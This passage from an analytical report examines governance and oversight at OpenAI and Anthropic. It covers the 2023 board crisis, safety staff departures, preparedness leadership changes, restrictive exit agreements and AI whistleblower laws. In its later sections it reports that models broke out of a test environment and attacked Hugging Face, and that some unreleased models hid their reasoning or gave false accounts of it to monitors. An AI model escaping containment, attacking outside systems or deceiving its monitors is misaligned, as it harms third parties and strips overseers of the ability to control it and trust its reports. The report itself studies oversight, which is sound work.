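Other facts suggest that oversight had already failed. ChatGPT came out a year before the dismissal, so the directors had long known that they were not hearing about major decisions. When they acted, they relied heavily on a 52-page memo by one executive, Sutskever. In a 2025 deposition, he said that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati and that he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors had not secured the support of the staff, the executives or Microsoft, and lost control within days.

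The idea that this was a personal dispute draws on the same memo, much of which concerned rivalries among executives. The New Yorker's reporters reviewed Sutskever's material and similar notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who now runs Anthropic, and found no "smoking gun" in either. Sutskever also testified that he had waited to seek Altman's removal until most directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. Taylor described the cause as "simply a breakdown in trust".

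That description is too narrow. Directors who depend on a chief executive for information can't supervise the company once they stop believing him, whatever the personal feelings involved. Bank examiners would treat this as a management problem under at least two factors in the 1996 text, the quality of internal information and the authority of a dominant individual. The evidence best fits a board that found a real problem, acted too slowly and then handled it badly.

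The crisis was a poor leading indicator for outsiders. People inside OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for about a year, but the public learned of the board's distrust only on the day it dismissed Altman. It is harder to say whether the crisis gave early warning of harm from OpenAI's products, because nobody has agreed on what harm would count or how soon it would have to follow.

### What an examiner could have established

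Many of the disputed events left records. An examiner could have compared the board's minutes with product release dates to see what directors knew about ChatGPT and the India release, and when. They could also have asked OpenAI's lawyers whether they had cleared the model Murati described, then checked the internal safety board's files. Sutskever made a similar allegation about the GPT-4 Turbo model in his memo, but he admitted in his deposition that he knew of it only secondhand and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

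Confidential access would also have helped staff raise concerns. Sutskever sent his memo to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear". An executive with such fears could have gone to an examiner months earlier, without first persuading a majority of the board.

Examiners can more easily show from records that a statement was false than that the speaker meant to deceive, and they would have had no special insight into whether OpenAI would do better under a different chief executive. But supervisors have options short of dismissing a chief executive. They could have required OpenAI to give its board written notice of every major release, along with the results of the safety review, and set a deadline for complying.

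WilmerHale had much of the access an examiner would have, but its lawyers reported to a committee of OpenAI's board rather than to a public authority, and that committee decided what to publish.

### Do directors' departures predict trouble?

An independent director's unexpected resignation can be a less public sign of trouble on a board. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015 working paper, published in the Review of Financial Studies in 2017) followed independent directors at 2,282 listed US companies from 1999 to 2010. Most of the 7,154 departures were easy to explain, usually by the director's age.

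To identify surprising departures, the researchers modeled how likely each director was to stay another year, based on the director's age, other jobs, attendance and committee seats, along with the company's performance and any recent change of chief executive. They counted a departure as a surprise if the model had given the director more than a 75% chance of staying. About 30% of departures met this test. The researchers then looked at what happened to the companies over the next 12 months.

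| Event within 12 months | Average risk | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Restated accounts because of irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
| Class action alleging securities fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| Extreme monthly fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or an acquisition that investors disliked | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

Surprise departures were followed by more trouble, but expected ones were not. Even a surprise departure was a weak warning. Adding 3.1 percentage points to the average risk gives about 22%, so nearly four in five companies would have none of these events in the following year.

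Fahlenbrach and colleagues also asked whether losing a director causes the trouble. If it does, trouble should also follow when a director dies. They studied 124 deaths and found no clear sign of worse accounting performance or more bad events afterwards. They concluded that directors probably leave because they see trouble coming and want to protect their reputations or avoid the extra work. However, 124 deaths is a small sample, and the researchers could not rule out that departures cause some extreme falls in share price.

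Little of this applies directly to the OpenAI crisis. The study is mainly about directors who leave quietly, while Toner and McCauley confronted the chief executive and lost. It also excludes any year in which more than five directors left a board, because that usually reflects a change in control. Five of OpenAI's six directors lost their seats in November 2023 alone, and Sutskever testified that several others had left in quick succession before that, for various reasons. The harms in the study are financial, and there are far too few AI developers to repeat it with harms from AI.

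The mechanism probably carries over to AI developers. Their independent directors also have inside information and reputations to protect, so an unexplained resignation deserves a follow-up question. The stated reason may reveal little, since only two directors cited a disagreement with management among the surprise departures that Fahlenbrach and colleagues could date precisely. Since 2004, US rules have required listed companies to disclose a director's departure within four business days. OpenAI and Anthropic have been moving toward stock market listings, which would bring them under those rules.

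### Board oversight of safety since 2023

In March 2024 OpenAI added three directors from outside the company, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, and set up new board committees and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, one of the safety staff who left in 2024, testified that she had worried the directors who joined after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

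OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. That September it made the committee independent of management. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The committee can delay the release of a model until its safety concerns are resolved. The 2023 board's main power was to dismiss the chief executive, and using it threatened the whole company. Directors can delay a single model with much less risk of a staff revolt.

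In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charities and could have challenged the change. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted several conditions:

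- The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
- The safety committee remains part of the nonprofit and can halt a release. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

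These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to quietly remove the safety committee's authority, but they do less to make the directors independent. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the nonprofit now owns 26% of the company and that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees little chance of another dramatic dismissal, because the new directors put more pressure on OpenAI to deliver returns to investors.

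Musk had also asked the court to undo the restructuring, arguing that it had taken away the nonprofit board's sole control of the business (Fortune, 2026). The judge dismissed the case because it was filed too late, so the restructuring stands, and the attorneys general remain the main public check on it. They obtained the company's agreement to specific terms, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo. But unlike the Federal Reserve, they have no examiners inside the company, so they would normally have to open an investigation to learn whether the safety committee was getting accurate information.

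## Departures of safety staff from OpenAI and Anthropic

Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then changed sides, never returned to OpenAI's office after the crisis, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication about AI. He formally left in May 2024 to start his own AI company. Many of the people responsible for safety at OpenAI left over the next two and a half years, and in 2026 a few researchers resigned publicly from Anthropic. Some gave detailed reasons and others gave few or none, so outsiders have to judge which departures reflect on how a company is run.

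### OpenAI in 2024

Sutskever and Jan Leike had jointly led Superalignment, a team OpenAI created to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. Leike resigned days after Sutskever, complaining that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. According to Lawfare, he also wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately.

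Leike's complaint about computing power is the most useful part of his statement because it could be checked against OpenAI's records. The Obsolete Newsletter cites a later Fortune report that the team never received its 20%.

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, estimated that the number of staff working on the long-term safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, names eight of those who left besides Sutskever and Leike, including John Schulman, one of the company's founders. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" and not acting together. He suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it, and he said its communications and lobbying staff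 had gained influence over what researchers could publish. In the reply Goldman quotes, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate, but did not dispute his figures.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left in October 2024 after six years. His announcement was much friendlier than Leike's. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, but added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. He wanted more independence, and the company's limits on what he could publish had "become too much" for him. OpenAI offered to support his new work, and he praised its growing investment in safety culture. OpenAI then split up his team, and some of the team's projects went to a new mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam, whose job was to promote the company's mission.

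### The departures of 2026

Several people publicly announced their departures in one week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he made no specific complaint about the company. CNN reported that Anthropic thanked him and said he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards.

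Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay the same week. She objected to OpenAI's plans for advertising because users had confided medical fears and relationship problems to ChatGPT without suspecting an ulterior motive.

At about the same time, Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* that OpenAI had closed Achiam's team, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed allowing pornographic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied, and that the firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

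Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff in July that he was leaving. OpenAI had just merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, a research leader, and it made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems under her. In a memo that Wired obtained, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen argued that the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions.

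OpenAI folded safety into research as its head of safety left, the second such merger in less than two years (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A head of safety who reports to a research leader may find it harder to delay that leader's models.

Achiam announced his own departure the same week. Brundage had handed part of the AGI readiness work to Achiam's team twenty-one months earlier, and that team no longer existed.

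Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he was not strictly a member of the safety staff. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because no rival would be as careful.

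Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of the resigning researcher's warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

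Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), and neither company immediately commented. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public concern surged in the following days and grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

In October David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, having led the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote in the Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, and wanted the kind of rigor found in nuclear plants. He repeated the criticism to NPR, calling the culture "broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead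 David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

### Three heads of preparedness

OpenAI's preparedness team tests whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. The team's head has changed repeatedly. The role is somewhat like that of a bank's chief risk officer, because the team's work underlies the company's safety framework.

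| Period | Who was responsible | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Until July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning |
| July 2024 to about March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | He moved to a team working on healthcare |
| About March 2025 to early 2026 | Several teams, with a staff committee in charge of governance | OpenAI appointed a new head |
| Early 2026 to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Moved after about five months |
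| Since July 2026 | Separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement | They report to Jain |

OpenAI did not publicly announce either of the first two changes. Obsolete learned of the second from Candela's LinkedIn page about three weeks after it happened. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Candela was focusing on work he was excited about and that the company had brought safety governance together under one committee. A former senior employee was more worried about Mądry's move, saying that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

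After Candela left the role, OpenAI appears to have gone about ten months without a head of preparedness, longer than Silicon Valley Bank went without a chief risk officer. Other people did the preparedness work in the meantime.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. Both agree about the new arrangement, though, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that its main weakness is that no single team now sees all the risks together. Whether OpenAI still has a "preparedness team" matters less than whether one person can review all the evidence on a model and stop its launch. An examiner could find that out by asking who signed off on the last few releases.

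None of the three heads resigned in protest, and all moved to other work. Counting the people who left OpenAI would therefore miss the turnover in one of its most important safety posts.

### What makes a departure informative

A departure is more informative when the person was in a position to know about the problem. Seniority is a rough guide to this, and Anthropic questioned Sharma's seniority when it said he had not been head of safety. But the work someone did can matter more than their title. Robinson led the safety reports for 12 launches, so he probably knew how much time OpenAI allowed for them. Coxon, a researcher who trained models, could describe his colleagues' attitudes but may have known little about how managers handled safety reviews.

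The stated reason for leaving also matters, particularly if others can check it, as they can with Leike's complaint about computing power but not with Sharma's letter. Hubinger and Marks made Coxon's account more credible because they risked their standing at a company where they still worked, but they confirmed only that researchers fear the technology and can't yet reliably control it. Coxon criticized both companies, so his resignation is better evidence about the industry than about Anthropic's management.

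Several departures from one team suggest a common cause, but a single person may leave for any number of private reasons. The February 2026 departures were less of a cluster than they seemed in the news, because Sharma and Hitzig worked for different companies, and Hitzig objected to advertising while Sharma gave no clear reason. The 2024 departures are a better example because so many of those who left had worked on the same problem at the same company.

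How a company handles a safety leader's job after a resignation may reveal more about its priorities than the resignation does. OpenAI named an interim successor at once when Heidecke left, but it closed Leike's and Brundage's teams when they left. Some of the work continued elsewhere, and Kokotajlo said that former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects. But a company can more easily cut such work gradually once the work has no leader or budget of its own.

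Where departing staff go is harder to interpret. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job for a nonprofit, as Brundage planned to, probably has a strong reason. One who moves to a rival to do similar work may prefer its approach to safety or may have had a better offer. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT responds to distressed users, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, according to TechBriefly (2026). Schulman also went to Anthropic, in August 2024, but by the following February he had joined Mira Murati's start-up. His first move is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was the safer company.

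### How unusual were the 2024 departures?

Kokotajlo's figures imply that 14 of about 30 people left in roughly the first eight months of 2024. To know whether that is a lot, we need an estimate of ordinary turnover, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish for safety staff. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI still employed 67% of its recruits after two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic. OpenAI's rate means that about 18% of recruits leave each year.

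If ordinary turnover is 20% a year, the share of people who stay for eight months is 0.8^(8/12), or 86.2%. The other 13.8%, about four people out of 30, leave. If each person decides independently, the binomial formula gives the chance that 14 or more of the 30 would leave within eight months.

| Assumed yearly turnover | Expected departures in eight months | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1 | 1 in 67,000 |
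| 30% | 6.3 | 1 in 600 |
| 40% | 8.7 | 1 in 34 |

Yearly turnover would have to be about 61% for 14 departures to be the expected number. The result also holds if Kokotajlo's count is moderately wrong. If only 10 of the 28 people had left, the chance of that many departures at 20% yearly turnover would still be only about three in 1,000.

Ordinary turnover almost certainly does not explain the departures. The calculation can't identify the cause, because colleagues do not decide independently whether to leave. They lose the same managers and projects, and they hear about the same job offers. Distrust of Altman or the closing of a single team could have produced these numbers, though OpenAI's decision to close the team would also need explaining.

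The figures also leave out anyone OpenAI hired. If it had recruited 14 equally good researchers, turnover would have been just as high but much less worrying. Kokotajlo had also defined the group he counted, and other people at the company worked on the safety of its current products.

OpenAI grew from 770 employees at the time of the board crisis to about 1,700 in October 2024. If Kokotajlo's numbers are right, long-term safety staff fell from about 4% of the workforce to about 1%. Growth alone would have cut their share to just under 2%.

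### Why departures can mislead

Executives outside safety also left OpenAI in 2026. Three from product and science teams announced their exits in April, and the head of enterprise sales left in June, five months after rejoining the company. Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, stepped down in July after medical leave, and Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, left in August. Fortune (2026) places Heidecke's exit in this series. One person told Axios that the departures were a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026).

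That source is anonymous and may have been defending the company, but the wider turnover does weaken the case that safety staff had a special reason to leave. A bank examiner would still worry about a company that lost so many senior people in five months, whatever their jobs.

Safety staff may also leave for money. Few people have experience making advanced AI systems safe, so rivals and start-ups can offer them a lot of money to move. OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned stock market listings could also make long-serving employees rich enough to leave for reasons unrelated to safety.

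The public mostly hears about staff who choose to speak publicly. Coxon reached an enormous audience in a day, while Mądry, whose job gave him a much better view of catastrophic risks, changed roles without an announcement. OpenAI also once required departing staff to promise not to criticize it if they wanted to keep their shares, so a quiet exit from that period is poor evidence that the person was content.

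Dismissals raise a different problem because the company gives the reason. On October 1, 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quoted OpenAI's statement that the three had broken its rules and its trust. Outsiders could not tell from the statement what the information was or why the researchers had shared it.

Several prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, consider the fear of human extinction from AI overblown. Someone who agrees will attribute some of these resignations to the leavers' beliefs, not to bad management. This objection is fairly strong against Coxon's general warning but much weaker against Leike's complaint, because a company that promises a team a fifth of its computing power should provide it, whether or not the team's fears are justified.

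### Did people leave before the trouble started?

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders can compare the dates of safety staff departures with this serious incident, but one incident is too few to establish a pattern.

Coxon and Robinson resigned after the attack became public, so their departures could not have been warning signs of it. Heidecke left a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed the attack, but the only public explanation was a reorganization, and an outsider had no reason to connect the departure with weak test environments. Leike complained about safety culture 26 months earlier. In that time, a company developing new technology quickly is likely to have some kind of incident, so almost any general warning would eventually seem justified.

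Leike's warning could still have been useful in 2024 without anyone predicting an attack on Hugging Face. An authority with access to OpenAI could have asked how much computing power the Superalignment team had received and who would take over its research.

### Measuring the strength of the risk staff

Researchers have studied risk staff at banks without counting resignations. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of risk departments at large US bank holding companies. The index covers whether the chief risk officer is a senior executive, how that person's pay compares with the chief executive's, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee is.

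Companies with a higher index before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better share performance and less exposure to extreme losses during it. From 1995 to 2010, a stronger risk department in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. This does not prove that the risk staff prevented the losses, since a cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. The index could help supervisors spot warning signs in either case.

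Ellul and Yerramilli measured authority, which a company can reduce without anyone resigning. A similar index for AI developers could record whether the head of safety reports to the chief executive, how that person's pay compares with that of the research leaders, and how long the post has been vacant. OpenAI's July 2026 reorganization would probably have lowered its score for reporting lines, because the memo placed the head of safety systems under a vice president who also leads research. Nobody has tested whether such an index predicts harm from AI, and a test would take many years because there are so few developers.

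## Whistleblowing at AI developers and the laws that protect it

Employees who think their company is taking dangerous risks can tell their managers, a public authority or the press. Their contracts may forbid some of these disclosures, and the law protects only some of them. At OpenAI, the contracts were the first obstacle to attract wide attention.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had departing employees sign an agreement that barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Piper wrote that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it (quoted in Willison, 2024). People who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, the stake they had already earned, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who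 left that April, refused to sign and so risked nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Sam Altman's reply that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Altman added that he had not known about the provision and should have. His first point offers limited reassurance, because the threat of losing equity can keep former employees quiet even if the company never carries it out.

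Leaked documents cast doubt on the second claim. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the terms. According to a later Vox report that Hasnain quotes, one letter told departing employees to sign a release "within 60 days in order to retain such Units". The letter carried the signature of Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

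Executives sometimes sign documents without reading them closely, so the signatures do not prove what Altman knew. But even by his own account, he did not know for about five years how OpenAI was silencing former staff, which a bank examiner would also count against management.

Within a week, OpenAI backed down. On May 23 it told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also removed the ban on criticism from those papers, and Kwon apologized. The company released former staff from the ban unless it had also promised not to criticize them.

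The reversal left OpenAI with another form of leverage over departing employees. Piper had reported that when some of them objected to losing their equity, OpenAI warned instead that it could exclude them from future share sales. Employees of a private company depend on such sales to turn their equity into cash, and a promise not to cancel equity does not guarantee that they can take part.

### The open letter and the complaint to the SEC

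Thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on June 4, 2024 (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated.

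The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

- They would not ban criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding equity.
- They would set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- They would let staff raise such concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

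The signatories accepted that staff should try the anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed.

The letter came with few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one from Kokotajlo in the accompanying press coverage. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might explain why they said so little. The New Yorker later reported that Microsoft had made an early release in India before a required safety review was complete. This seems to be the same episode. If so, a complaint that seemed weak in 2024 had some basis, although it came too late to prevent the release.

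Anonymous whistleblowers also complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, lists four alleged violations in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The contracts' ban on criticism made no exception for reports to the SEC. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, so whistleblowers would have had to identify themselves to the company first. Employees also had to keep the agreements secret and give up the rewards that Congress created for people who report securities violations.

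The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure clause, fine the company for each improper one and make it tell staff about their rights. No federal agency regulated AI safety, so they relied on securities law, which could cover the contracts but not a complaint that a model was dangerous.

Senator Chuck Grassley took up the case in a letter to Altman. Grassley (2024) cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date it had set itself. Employees told the newspaper that the company had "squeezed" the process. Grassley asked whether OpenAI had changed its contracts, and how many employees had sought permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023.

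### Reports in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, arguing that the nonprofit should keep control of the company. The filing put their names and reasons on the record, but they had already left OpenAI and described its structure more than any current danger.

The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive at OpenAI, in January 2026 is harder to judge. OpenAI said the reason was discrimination by Beiermeister, who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety in the weeks before. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation, and they think the uncertainty alone discourages others at the company from speaking. An examiner could at least check whether anyone had accused Beiermeister of discrimination before the safety objections.

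The broadest report so far is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article published on November 24, 2026. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. In tests, the models have been difficult or even impossible to contain. Some hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

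Some staff think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There is also debate about keeping future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company might slow down or hold back, even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed training one recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

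More than two dozen sources is a lot for a report of this kind, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and nobody outside knows what share of them agree with the sources. The claims about the models' behavior are the most useful because test records could confirm or refute them. They also fit what the companies say in public. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

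That agreement makes the article better evidence about the technology than about how the companies are run. The complaint about management is narrower, that staff fear executives will put profits ahead of safety, and employees at more than one company think their executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. These are opinions, but people who attend the meetings are well placed to form them.

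The timing is better than in most of the earlier cases, since the companies have not yet released the models. But unreleased models can do harm, and Mills notes that such models carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July.

### What the laws cover

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Must the recipient act? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law's safety rules | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can deal with it | Large developers must give monthly updates on internal reports. The Attorney General need not act. | In force since January 1, 2026 |
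| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | Not covered | Not covered | No | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with the EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learned of the problem through work | Violations of the AI Act | The company, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and in some cases the public | National authorities must follow up and normally reply within three months | Protection has applied since August 2, 2026 |
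| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Employees, and contractors in a later version | A "substantial and specific" danger, or a violation of law | Government bodies, or people inside the company | No | Proposed |

#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects an employee who reports a danger only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that it results from a catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Beiermeister's concerns about children would probably not qualify.

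The law also protects a fairly small group. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments removed contractors, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the late changes for narrowing who qualifies. David Robinson, who led safety reports at OpenAI, would almost certainly have been covered before he resigned, but Jacob Coxon, who researched training at Anthropic, might not have been.

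Other employees can partly rely on California's general whistleblower law, which lets them report violations of SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so if a company skips a test it promised in its framework, any employee can report a violation of law without having to show that a catastrophe might follow.

The law helps employees who qualify when they sue. If a company fires a safety tester after she reports a danger to the Attorney General, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A judge can block the dismissal while the case continues, and the company may have to pay her legal fees if she wins.

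SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. OpenAI's directors received no such regular reports in 2023 and learned of some problems only by chance. But SB 53 would not cover many of the complaints in Ilya Sutskever's memo about Altman, because they did not involve a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law.

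SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. OpenAI could not lawfully use its old exit agreement to keep a covered employee from reporting to the Attorney General. The law does not protect disclosures to journalists or on social media, so it would not protect Axios's sources.

The Attorney General "may" pass employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law sets no deadline and does not require an investigation, so a report to the state does not yet trigger action the way a bank's capital shortfall does.

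#### New York

New York's original law protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, omits these protections, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final law has no whistleblower protections.

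The loss is limited because New York already has a general whistleblower law that covers more than reports of lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues call the state an exception in this respect. The RAISE Act also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank supervisor. The office can write rules and demand additional reports from developers, so it will have more scope than California's officials to examine how a company is run. But the act doesn't give employees a special channel for reporting to the office.

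#### The European Union

The AI Act relies on a general 2019 EU directive that protects people who report violations of many kinds of EU law. It has the broadest coverage of the laws discussed here and is the only one that sets deadlines for the authorities. National authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently, and tell the whistleblower within three months, or six in justified cases, what they have done. A whistleblower can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public faces imminent danger.

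The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. But the directive's deadlines bind national authorities, not the AI Office, so the strongest duty to respond does not clearly apply to the body most likely to receive a report about OpenAI or Anthropic. An employee in San Francisco may also find it hard to enforce EU protections against an American employer.

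#### The federal proposals

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues consider the act the strongest proposal because it would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for a danger to qualify. Federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for government employees for decades.

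Sayidali and colleagues argue that if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body, current law might not have protected them. SB 53 would have protected a covered employee only if the likely damage was large enough. The federal proposal would protect employees who reasonably believed there was a specific danger. It would also stop companies from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration, but it would not require anyone to investigate the danger.

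Congress could also weaken existing protections. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). SB 53 yields to federal law where the two conflict, so its protections for employees could depend on how Congress words the override.

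### How often employees expose wrongdoing

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with about 17% of detections, more than auditors (about 10%) or the SEC (about 7%), whose jobs include looking for fraud. Journalists and industry regulators each accounted for about 13%. No single group could be relied on to catch most frauds.

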